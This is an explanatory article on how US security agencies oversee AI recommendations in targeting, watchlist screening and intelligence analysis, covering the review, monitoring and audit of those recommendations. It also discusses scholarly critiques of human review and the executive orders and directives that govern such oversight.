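# Human oversight of AI in government security agencies: orders, review of recommendations and audit

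## How AI recommendations become government decisions

Human oversight of AI in security agencies is the work officials do to check, monitor and if necessary stop the AI systems that help armed forces, intelligence services, border agencies and police decide whom to search, what to investigate and what to strike. Most of these systems produce recommendations, which are outputs such as a match, a risk score, a target or a draft finding that propose a decision or action to an official. The official decides whether to accept the recommendation, and the state acts on that decision. To keep people responsible for the result, a government has to involve them in this process, give them time and information, and check afterwards whether they did their job.

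Official US documents written since autumn 2026 use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" for AI. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of September 29, introduced the change. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now, that statutes keep their wording, and that agencies need not rewrite earlier documents. The president's science adviser had until late November to propose a new statutory definition, which only Congress can adopt. Researchers use "superintelligence" differently, for a hypothetical machine that outperforms people at every mental task.

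### From data to action

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes between predictions, recommendations, decisions and actions. The distinction is useful here because a different person can intervene at each point. Software that labels a shape in a drone video as a probable missile launcher has made a prediction. When it proposes the launcher as a target, it has made a recommendation. The commander makes the decision by approving the strike, and the crew takes the action by firing.

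The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that the US Defense Department (also called the Department of War since September 2025) runs in all its combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations. A recommendation in Maven starts as data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, the platform takes in more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. The people who run a source can stop an error at this stage by withdrawing old imagery or marking a building as a no-strike site, but they don't know which recommendation their data will feed.

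Maven's image-recognition software, which engineers trained on millions of labelled pictures, then draws yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. Another component, the "AI Asset Tasking Recommender", proposes which aircraft or other platform should attack, and with which munition. At this stage, the office that manages the system can raise the confidence level required before a box appears on screen, or switch off a faulty model. A memo that Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg signed on March 9, 2026 gave the department 30 days to move oversight of Maven from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, to the Chief Digital and AI Officer.

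A targeter then reviews the proposal and accepts or rejects it. If it is accepted, a commander decides whether to authorise the strike, normally with a military lawyer's advice. The crew can also refuse until the weapon is released. According to tportal's *Pentagon prelomio*, a Croatian report that draws on Reuters, Palantir answers its critics that its software makes no decisions about lethal force and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets.

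A person may formally make the decision while knowing little about why the system recommended it. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) recounts Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's findings about an army targeter who began as a sceptic but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little view of why the machine had flagged each target. This is only one anecdote, but his conduct resembles automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it.

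The volume of targets helps explain his behaviour. Manson put Maven's output at about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. Tom's Hardware reports that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, the director of the geospatial agency, claimed 1,000 recommendations an hour. His figure is a poor guide to an ordinary day, because it describes what the system can generate and he gave it at Palantir's own conference. Neither figure comes with an error rate. Tom's Hardware also reports that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people, achieved targeting output comparable to that of a 2,000-person cell in the Iraq war. If so, far fewer people now look at each target. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that a human's approval may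 not be enough to secure human control.

Watchlist screening follows the same path. In the US Secure Flight programme, airlines send each passenger's name, birth date and sex to the Transportation Security Administration, whose software compares them with government watchlists and flags possible matches. At a border post, the comparison may also use the traveller's face. Whoever keeps the list can prevent a false match by correcting or deleting an entry, an analyst can clear one by comparing details that the software lacked, and the officer at the desk can still let the traveller through. Unlike a person inside a yellow box on a targeter's screen, the traveller is also present and may be able to show that she only shares a name with somebody on the list.

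In intelligence work, the recommendation is harder to recognise because it often takes the form of a ranking or a text. *AI and expertise*, an article in a CIA journal by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a form of delegation, in which decision-makers leave observing and interpreting events to a service because they cannot be everywhere themselves. An analyst who uses AI to sort intercepts or draft a finding delegates part of this work to software. According to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed in April 2026 that the agency had produced its first intelligence report without human involvement, and he expected "AI co-workers" in all its analytic platforms within two years. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*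 reports that he said these assistants would help analysts draft assessments, verify findings and spot trends, while humans would keep making the important decisions.

An analyst can stop a bad draft by checking it against the sources, and her supervisor can refuse to release it. Neither can do so if the report goes out without anyone handling it. According to SoylentNews, Whitworth announced that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence to military commands, with "no human hands" in its dissemination. The commander who reads such a report may be the first person to see it, and unless someone labels it, he has no reason to treat it as a recommendation. In triage, nobody sees an intercept that the software ranks at the bottom, so nobody can disagree with the ranking.

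### Review, monitoring and audit

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms people use to monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. Security agencies divide this work by when it happens and who does it.

In a review, a person examines one recommendation before anyone acts on it. The reviewer either accepts the recommendation or overrides it, which means rejecting or changing it. Monitoring is continuous observation of a system's overall outputs, use and effects. In an audit, people from outside the operating unit later examine whether the reviews and monitoring took place and whether they worked.

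Suppose a supplier updates the matching software in a watchlist system and introduces a fault. A reviewer who clears one wrongly matched traveller has done her job but learns nothing about the fault. A colleague who monitors the system can see that matches for one group of surnames doubled overnight, but he can't tell from the totals which travellers were wrongly matched. Six months later, an auditor checks the records and finds that reviewers accepted most of those matches within seconds of opening them, which the reviewers had no reason to report themselves.

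Mitchell and colleagues argue that checking an AI system's outputs cannot reliably catch its errors, because the outputs alone don't show how often errors occur or what patterns they follow. Their position paper is mainly about AI agents that carry out many steps in a row, so it carries less weight for a system that issues single matches. The surname example suggests that the argument also applies to such a system, at least for faults that show up only across many matches.

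Auditors need records of how a recommendation became a decision. Darapaneni and colleagues use the term "decision–action lineage" for an auditable chain from source data to recommendation, decision and effect, with a minimum set of entries at each stage. If an agency logs only the click, an auditor can establish that an official accepted a target but not what evidence the official had on the screen, and so cannot judge whether accepting it was reasonable.

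### In, on and over the loop

"The loop" means a decision-making process that runs through an algorithm. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites *Humans in the Loop*, by the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), for this usage. A person's position relative to the loop determines what happens if that person does nothing.

A human in the loop must approve each decision before it takes effect, while a human on the loop watches and can intervene, so the action proceeds if they do nothing. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing paper on autonomous weapons, applies "on the loop" to weapons whose operators can monitor and halt an engagement. It reserves "out of the loop" for weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Someone still chooses to activate such a weapon and sets its limits. That person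 is over the loop, which means they set objectives and check aggregate results.

People in each position see different problems. The person in the loop examines one case closely, with whatever evidence the interface offers, but misses patterns across cases and options the software never displayed. The person on the loop watches the flow of cases and can notice a surge or a stoppage, but will miss a wrong recommendation that looks like the right ones. He also needs enough time between the output and the action to halt anything. The official over the loop can see error rates drift from month to month, but she sees a wrongly searched traveller only as part of a percentage, and usually after the search.

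One system can have people in all three positions, and the labels alone are not enough to show how much those people decide. Under the older wording for weapons, an "in the loop" weapon may engage only targets "selected by a human operator", a phrase that the Congressional Research Service's 2020 edition quotes from Defense Department policy. A lawyer could argue that a person who clicks to accept a target proposed by software has selected it, in which case the targeter in Manson's account would meet the definition with every click.

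The phrase "human in the loop" can also refer to several different roles. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to aviation, where the human is there to prevent unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential acts; and to machine learning, where human responses are used for further training. Crootof, Kaminski and Price likewise describe a wide range of roles that lawmakers might expect the human to play. They conclude that policymakers should regulate the human and machine as one system instead of merely adding a person. If an order requires a human in the loop without specifying the role, each agency has to decide for itself what that person does.

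### Who answers for the result

The operator, the official or unit that uses the system, works most directly with its recommendations but has the least say over how the system is designed. Operators can override individual outputs, but they rarely choose the software or the number of colleagues who share the work.

The agency head makes those choices and also answers for how fast the agency adopts AI, and these duties can conflict. In mid-2026, CIA Director John Ratcliffe said, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). He promised to correct course, which requires someone in the agency to notice mistakes.

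The head of government sets the rules for agencies and decides who coordinates them. In the United States, the president sets these rules largely through orders. In October 2026 President Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" that includes the vice president and the treasury secretary, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Clayton's office also oversees the intelligence agencies, which use AI heavily.

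A US inspector general works inside an agency but reports to both its head and Congress. Inspectors general can demand files and interview staff, and they publish their findings or pass them on. They can recommend that an agency stop using an AI system but usually cannot order it to.

Congress can require human oversight of AI by passing a law or refusing money, but it relies on the agencies for information. The Straits Times' *‘Little lily pads’* cites two people familiar with the matter who said that members of Congress and their staff briefly stopped receiving reports from the intelligence director's office after the US strikes on Iran in June 2025, and again after US forces captured the Venezuelan president in January 2026. Which party controls Congress also matters. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026)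 lists surveillance and government technology among the subjects that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate.

Courts can bind everyone else on this list, but they mostly act only when an agency needs a warrant or a person claims an injury. A traveller whom officers pull aside knows that something happened, if not why, but someone whose messages an algorithm moved to the top of an analyst's queue will probably never find out, and so will not be able to challenge the recommendation in court. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a study that focuses on Britain, concludes that intelligence services use such tools almost entirely in secret, and it has to infer much of what the tools do.

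### An invented unit

Agencies publish too little to show how review, monitoring and audit work together in one office, so this section describes an invented unit. It belongs to no country, and none of its figures come from a real system.

The unit's AI system issues 4,000 recommendations a day. Of these, 2%, or 80, are wrong in a way that would lead the agency, if an official acted on one, to search, investigate or strike the wrong person or place, or to overlook the right one. Nobody in the unit knows in advance which 80 they are. Each reviewer has six hours a day for review after briefings, breaks and paperwork. The daily volume is of the same order as what Manson reported for Maven. The 2% is an assumption, and a real system could do better or much worse. The unit's head decides how many reviewers there are and how many minutes each spends on a recommendation.

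## Deciding what the oversight is for

The head of the invented unit can assign people to watch its screens without knowing what they are there to achieve. *Humans in the Loop* lists nine roles for such a person, from correcting errors to slowing a process down. The five purposes that matter most for a security agency are catching errors, keeping a legally responsible decision-maker, respecting the person affected, being able to stop the system, and learning how it fails. Each requires different people, information and powers.

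An overseer who is there to catch errors needs evidence that the system did not produce. This includes source material, such as the original drone footage or intercept, and facts the software lacked, such as a call that morning reporting that families had moved into the building. She also needs time to check recommendations against this evidence and the authority to override them without asking permission. Whatever her rank, she fails if wrong recommendations get past her nearly as often as they would have without her, or if she rejects so many correct ones that the total number of mistakes rises.

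A legally responsible decision-maker must have rank. Before signing, a commander has to know what the law permits, how often the system was wrong in tests and what his staff checked, and he must be free to refuse without ending his career. He can approve a class of actions in advance, with limits on place, time and expected harm, and answer for everything done within those limits without looking at every image. This arrangement can succeed even if the commander never makes the unit more accurate, but it fails if an investigator cannot establish who decided, or if the person named had no real chance to decide otherwise.

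Respect for the person affected is also separate from accuracy. Even if watchlist software were right about every name, a traveller could reasonably expect to explain herself to somebody before officers searched her. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, points out that research on oversight usually centres on the professional who operates the system, although the person subject to the decision is the one who needs room to understand and question it. The officer at the desk therefore has to see why the software flagged her, tell her at least part of the reason, and be able to let her go. Covert surveillance rules out that conversation, and the nearest substitute is probably a security-cleared lawyer who argues her side before anyone approves the surveillance. This kind of oversight has failed if nobody considers what she said or might have said, even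 when the match was right.

To stop a system, an official needs a functioning control loop. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as sensing, decision-making and intervention, with enough capacity and reaction time to cope with disturbances. In the unit, a duty officer would need current figures, a written threshold for stopping, a switch that works without the supplier's help, and another way to do the work in the meantime. Each part can fail separately. The figures may arrive a day late, or the officer may be unable to tell a fault from a real surge in enemy activity. The switch may block new recommendations while crews go on acting on the old ones. The measure of failure is the harm done between the first sign of trouble and the halt.

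Oversight meant to learn how a system fails happens mostly after the event. Analysts sample what reviewers accepted, what they rejected and what the software ranked too low for anyone to see, then find out what was true. They also need somebody who will change or withdraw the model when they report a pattern. If the same error keeps recurring, this oversight has failed. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, distinguish this learning from oversight of decisions. People who give a system feedback during training form a real loop, they argue, but nobody designed that loop to protect anyone from a bad decision. If an agency retrains a model on its reviewers' clicks and the reviewers mostly click "accept", the model will learn to repeat its mistakes.

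One person can seldom serve all five purposes. The commander, who can call off a strike, has no time to compare footage, and the analyst who has time lacks that power. *Humans in the Loop* describes a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses and overlook the new problems the combination creates.

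### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Many rules are based on the assumption that a person will improve the outcome. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined that assumption in 41 laws, guidelines, court rulings and manuals from around the world. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output, so his argument is against review and does not rule out monitoring or audit.

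Green begins with what the documents require. Twenty of them, all proposed or enacted laws, restrict decisions that an agency makes "solely" by automated means. An agency can avoid such a restriction by giving a person a token role in the decision. Another fourteen emphasize that officials keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm, but Green argues that officials tend to use this discretion badly. London police who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several US jurisdictions, by contrast, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates.

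The remaining seven documents call for "meaningful" review but do not define it precisely. They suggest that a reviewer must be free to disagree, must understand the system and must weigh all the relevant information. Green observes that most judges are already free to disagree, and that this freedom has not made their overrides better. He cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust wrong outputs more, and others in which automation bias persisted after training.

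He attributes these results to a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. An agency buys a system because it outperforms the staff, then asks the same staff to check its predictions, even though judging a prediction can be harder than making one.

Green draws a second conclusion from this, that requiring human review helps flawed systems into use. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, software that scores a defendant's risk of future arrest, at sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It then upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because courts have no reason to use a score that may not change any sentence, and the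 court's worries about errors and bias still apply to a score that may.

The requirement also moves blame downwards. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had put the system's error rate at 96%, and he and the suppliers had chosen to use it. Green adds that even perfect reviewers would not fix a system that is unjust when it works, such as mass surveillance, and that removing its errors would make it harder to oppose.

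The claim about reviewers has better support than the claim about legitimacy. Green draws mainly on courts, police, welfare offices and laboratories, so it is unclear how large the effect is among targeters and intelligence analysts. He also reports a counterexample from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who decide which reports of child neglect to investigate overrode many of their algorithm's errors. He accepts that better design could help, for instance by requiring reviewers to commit to a preliminary decision before seeing the recommendation.

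On legitimacy, Green shows that courts and agencies point to human reviewers when they defend a system. He does not compare them with similar agencies that had no reviewers, some of which might have adopted the same software anyway. His evidence is also mostly about accuracy, and a commander who does not improve accuracy can still be the person who answers in court. Green would object that the court should question whoever bought the system. *Humans in the Loop* proposes a middle position, which is to regulate person and machine as one system, on the model of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices.

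### Justifying a system before adoption, when the records are secret

Green would make an agency justify the whole arrangement of algorithms and reviewers in two stages before adopting it. He does not want to remove the reviewers and let the algorithms run alone.

In the first stage the agency must write a report showing that the use does not cross a "red line", beyond which no degree of accuracy could excuse it. The agency then considers how much individual discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is for that task. Green would have the agency rely mainly on the algorithm when it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. People should decide alone when the decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In mixed cases people also decide alone by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only if tests show that it improves their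 decisions. Green wants these tests run first with laypeople, which is quick and cheap, and then with practitioners. The agency must also plan how it will track overrides once the system is running.

In the second stage the agency publishes the report, and the public or "a democratically accountable body" approves or rejects it. For cities, Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, as a model. Departments there need the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology. For federal agencies, he suggests using the procedure for making regulations, in which an agency announces a proposal, takes comments and answers them.

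A secret agency could carry out most of the first stage. The invented unit could have its own analysts work old cases with known outcomes, with and without the system, and compare the results. Laypeople could not see those cases, but they could work on an unclassified imitation. Green's standard for trustworthiness is harder to meet, because he wants transparency about source code, training data and development, and would not let governments adopt algorithms that are "hidden from public scrutiny". Applied literally, this standard excludes almost every classified system, whatever its error rate.

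The second stage fails if it requires publication. But "democratically accountable body" could also mean a legislative committee with security clearances that approves the report in private. This would be a much weaker check than the one in Cambridge, where residents at a council meeting can point out what the police left out. A closed committee knows roughly what the agency tells it, and the US intelligence director's office has twice stopped sending reports to Congress for a time. Legislators could compensate in part by hiring cleared experts who run their own tests, and by letting each approval expire. The agency could publish the kind of use and its test results while withholding targets and sources.

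Even if carried out in secret, the first stage would change who is accountable. Before staff saw any recommendations, the agency's head would have to sign a statement that they can do the checking asked of them, and attach the evidence. If the statement later proved baseless, an inspector general would do better to start with the head who signed it than with the last person who approved a recommendation.

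### Nominal reviewers and misplaced blame

Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" for talk of a "human in the loop" that puts a system in the best possible light and leaves out its drawbacks, as greenwashing does for polluters. They see a legal incentive for companies to declare that a human was involved and explain nothing further. The European Union's data protection law gives certain rights only to people subject to decisions made "solely" by machine, and a proposed directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, left out systems in which a human played a part.

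They suggest asking, whenever the phrase appears, whether the person is involved during training or when the system makes decisions. If the person is involved in decisions, they suggest asking what effect that person has and whether anyone has shown it. Where no effect is evident, they suspect humanwashing. Palantir's assurance that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets is incomplete by this standard because it omits how often those people change the outcome.

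An agency could reply that few overrides may mean the system is good. It can check this by placing wrong recommendations among the real ones and counting how many its reviewers catch. It could also reply that it keeps a person for legal responsibility, which does not depend on changing outcomes. That is legitimate as long as the agency does not also advertise the reviewer as a safeguard against error. *Humanwashing* is a short conceptual paper and does not estimate how common the practice is. Wilson and colleagues accept that people and machines can work well together if designers attend to what each can see and when each can intervene.

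Even a reviewer whose role is only nominal can be identified by name, and may be the first person investigators find. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to the part of a car designed to crush in a collision. The crumple zone protects the driver, whereas the operator who absorbs the blame protects the technological system and whoever built and ran it.

Her most detailed case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble and had kept the reactor running. Within two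 weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission described systemic problems, but it too wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

The case is also relevant to the power to stop a system. The operators could intervene and did, but they made things worse because their instrument readings were misleading. A targeter who can reject a target but cannot see why the software proposed it is in a similar position, and if he approves a strike that hits a clinic, the log will record his approval.

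Operators do sometimes cause accidents, and people who expect no blame may stop looking. Elish herself writes that the operators' actions worsened the meltdown. Green would still hold operators responsible when the agency could reasonably have expected them to do what it asked. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) likewise recommends that the law assign responsibility according to how the agency set up the human's role, since many failures are outside that person's control. A reviewer who had ten minutes, the original footage and the power to refuse should answer for not looking. If the reviewer had only eight seconds and a yellow box, the person who set that time limit should be held responsible instead, or at least first.

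Secrecy can also have the opposite effect, so that nobody is blamed. The operators in Elish's cases were blamed in newspapers, but the public seldom learns who approved a covert operation, and an agency may find this the easiest way to avoid embarrassment.

### What real review costs

Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that if an agency gives its reviewers the time and evidence they need, it will lose much of the benefit it bought the AI for, at least if the AI is general-purpose. A general-purpose AI here is one that runs on a large language model and takes on any task a user can describe.

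Relins and Birks begin their argument with narrow tools, which do a single task. Face-matching software gives a score, and tests have established how often it is wrong. The officer doesn't recheck the calculation, but adds information the software lacked, for instance that the suspect was in custody that day. A language model that summarises an intelligence file does the analyst's own job. To find an error in the summary, she must either already know the correct analysis, in which case she did not need the summary, or repeat the work herself. An agency therefore cannot have both the full productivity gain and real human judgement over the same work. Checking is harder still because a language model writes fluently whether or not it is right. Relins and Birks want police to prefer narrow tools where these are adequate, and to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have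 evidence on how it behaves in particular police tasks.

Their paper is a preprint awaiting peer review, and it relies on reasoning rather than measurements of how long checking takes. Checking is often quicker than writing. If a report takes an analyst six hours to write and two to check against the intercepts it cites, she saves four. But she will only have checked what the report contains. If the model left out the one intercept that pointed the other way, she has to search the file to find it, which takes up most of the four hours she saved. How much time an agency can save therefore depends on which errors it is willing to miss. It may accept some omissions in a routine summary, but when a finding could lead to a strike, it should have the analyst search the file.

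Another reply is that agencies also use AI for work they never had the staff to do. If analysts could read only one intercept in twenty, software that sorts the other nineteen can be useful even if it does the job less well than an analyst reading them in full. Relins and Birks themselves list finding patterns in large volumes of data as a possible benefit.

Others object that heavy review does harm by causing delay. A mobile launcher can drive away while a reviewer studies the picture, and a warning of an attack is of little use after the attack has happened. CIA Director Ratcliffe's remark that his agency can't wait for a "risk-free approach" reflects a similar concern, though he was speaking about how fast the agency adopts technology. An agency can buy software quickly and still give an analyst half an hour to review each draft.

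Some scholars support the objection that people err too. *Humans in the Loop* cites Alex Miller, who argued in 2018 for replacing human decision-makers with algorithms to reduce bias. Nicholson Price, one of its three authors, has written that doctors make many mistakes and often won't improve medical AI. Green partly agrees, warning that too much human involvement can make decisions worse when the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion.

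If all 80 of the invented unit's daily errors propose an action against the wrong person or place, and reviewers catch half of them but also wrongly reject 2% of the 3,920 correct recommendations, they prevent 40 mistakes and make about 78 new ones. The daily total rises from 80 to 118. Review reduces the number of mistakes only when c × p is greater than f × (1 − p), where p is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c is the share of those that reviewers catch, and f is the share of correct ones that they reject. To reduce mistakes at this catch rate, the unit's reviewers would have to reject fewer than about 1% of the correct recommendations.

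A simple count of mistakes treats them all as equally bad, but in this work they rarely are. If a wrong strike does more than about twice the harm of a missed one, the same error-prone reviewers are worth having. An agency that argues for lighter review because people make mistakes should state the rate of each kind of error and the weight it gives to each.

The last argument is that adversaries may let their own machines act without waiting for human approval. It is strongest when decisions must be made within seconds, and governments have largely accepted it in those cases. By 2016 more than thirty states had air, rocket and missile defences that could operate autonomously under human supervision, according to a report by Paul Scharre that *Humans in the Loop* cites.

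It is weaker in other respects. An opponent who knows that nobody examines the targets can feed the system decoys. Also, speed is an objection only to review before the action. A commander can set limits the day before, and analysts can study a sample the day after, without delaying any shots. Besides, most of what security agencies decide with AI is slower than missile defence. A rocket may arrive in under a minute, but an agency can usually wait an hour for somebody to check the date of birth before adding a name to a watchlist.

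## Issuing the order in the United States

Most US rules on how security agencies oversee their AI are orders that one part of the executive branch gives to another. The president can sign an executive order or a national security memorandum, the White House budget office can send agencies a memorandum, and a department can issue a directive to its own staff. The form of a rule affects which officials have to follow it, who can read it and who can cancel it.

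### Executive orders, memoranda and directives

An executive order can bind every agency under the president, but it cannot override a statute. It is also the most public of these forms. Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025) notes that executive orders are numbered, cite the president's authority for issuing them and appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Anyone could read Executive Order 14409, on AI and cybersecurity, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) three days after President Trump signed it.

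A national security memorandum draws on the same presidential authority as an executive order. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded in 2000 that a presidential directive has the same legal effect whatever its form. But the president addresses a memorandum to particular officials, need not publish it in the Federal Register, and can classify all or part of it. The current memorandum on AI, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), went to fifteen officials, from the secretary of state to the national cyber director. The White House posted the text, and the Office of the Federal Register included it in the official compilation of presidential documents as *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026).

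The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget, issues memoranda that tell agencies how to carry out orders and statutes. It normally publishes them, and agencies have reason to comply because OMB also reviews their spending requests. A department directive applies only to the department that issues it. The department's leaders can usually change it without asking the White House, and they need not draw attention to the change. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) "quietly" revised its AI directive in September 2026, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

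The official who issued one of these texts, or a successor, can cancel it with a signature. President Biden issued his main order on AI, Executive Order 14110, in October 2023, and Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Later that week, in an order reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. OMB replaced its own AI memorandum that April.

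A lower-ranking text can last longer. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, dates from 2012 and has stayed in force through three changes of president, with one major revision in 2023. The armed forces have their own reasons for wanting weapons that do what operators expect, and this probably protected the directive more than its legal status did.

Five texts matter most for the oversight of security agencies' own AI. The first is no longer in force.

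| Text | Which uses | Who must oversee | What they must do | Who may waive it | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework to National Security Memorandum 25 (October 2024, rescinded June 2026) | Listed prohibited and high-impact uses in national security systems | Trained operators and accountable officials | Assess risks, test, monitor, oversee decisions | Chief AI officer, for the minimum practices | Agency leaders and the national security adviser |
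| NSPM-11 (June 2026) | All AI that national security bodies adopt | Commanders and agency heads | Keep the ability to monitor and correct | No provision for uses of AI | Left to a later policy |
| Defense Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Commanders and operators, plus senior officials for some weapons | Exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Deputy secretary, for the senior review | Congress, when the directive changes |
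| OMB memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) | High-impact AI outside national security systems | Trained agency staff | Assess, test, monitor, intervene, offer appeals | Chief AI officer, for the minimum practices | OMB and the public |
| DHS Directive 139-08 (September 2026 version) | DHS's AI, including national security systems | DHS staff | Oversee high-impact uses, never arrest or search on AI output alone | Chief AI officer, for any requirement | No notice to Congress or the public, according to a critic |

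### The 2024 framework

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on October 24, 2024. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, summarises it as an instruction to lead the development of safe AI, use AI for national security and establish governance frameworks. A companion document, the Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security, contained the working rules.

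The framework began by prohibiting certain uses of AI. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone. They could not remove human involvement from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. They also could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people.

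The framework also prohibited agencies from circulating an intelligence report based solely on AI output unless they warned readers clearly enough for them to recognise it as such. The CIA disclosed its first report produced without human involvement in April 2026, while the framework still applied, so anyone who circulated that report had to warn its readers. The "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence that Whitworth promised from Maven was due in June 2026, the month Trump rescinded the rule.

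The framework allowed other uses subject to conditions. It treated a use as high-impact if the output served as a principal basis for a decision that could seriously endanger national security, rights or safety. Examples were identifying a person in real time from biometrics alone to take military or police action, and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist when this could deprive them of their liberty or their right to enter the country.

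For such uses, an agency had to follow minimum practices. Before deployment, it had to assess the risks and the quality of the data, and test the system under realistic conditions. After deployment, it had to monitor the system, train operators to recognise automation bias, and make particular people accountable for decisions based on the system's output. It also had to give staff a way to refer difficult cases to senior officials.

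For the invented unit, the framework required somebody to oversee decisions based on the 4,000 daily recommendations, but it did not specify how many minutes a reviewer should have or how many of the 80 errors she should catch. It called for "appropriate" human consideration and left agencies to judge their own compliance. A chief AI officer could also waive minimum practices in writing, for instance if they would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. An inspector general could still ask for the risk assessment and the test results, and an agency's failure to produce them would have been informative.

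### NSPM-11 and the accountable commander

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed NSPM-11, which rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" and so also ended the framework. The White House's *Fact Sheet* explains the decision by describing NSM-25 as outdated and blaming it for "ideological mandates" and for making the armed forces dependent on single suppliers.

The new memorandum covers all AI that the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies adopt, and does not sort uses by risk. Under NSPM-11, commanders, directors and agency heads "remain responsible and accountable" for meeting a list of obligations at every level of command. National security bodies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and their use of it must respect US civil liberties and the laws that protect Americans' privacy. The list does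 not include a mistaken strike on foreign civilians, but a commander would still answer for one under the law of war and military law, as before.

NSPM-11 uses the phrase "human oversight" once, when it accuses US competitors of using AI with little regard for it. The memorandum's closest thing to a duty of oversight is its requirement that AI systems be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed".

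The head of the hypothetical unit could satisfy this definition with a daily chart of targets that turned out to be wrong and a procedure for switching off a faulty model, without anyone examining any of the 4,000 recommendations before acting on it. The definition also sets no time limit for the correction. An agency can apologise and fix a watchlist entry after learning from "outcomes" that its software confused two travellers, but after a strike on the wrong house, the unit can only try to prevent further mistakes.

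This is arguably a sensible division of labour, because a missile defence crew and an office that drafts intelligence reports need different kinds of oversight, and a president's staff is badly placed to write rules for both. The memorandum also gave officials 120 days to develop a training curriculum and to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. Both would help a commander who has to answer for a system he did not choose. But the memorandum does not require anyone to give him the test results, or the staff and freedom to act on them.

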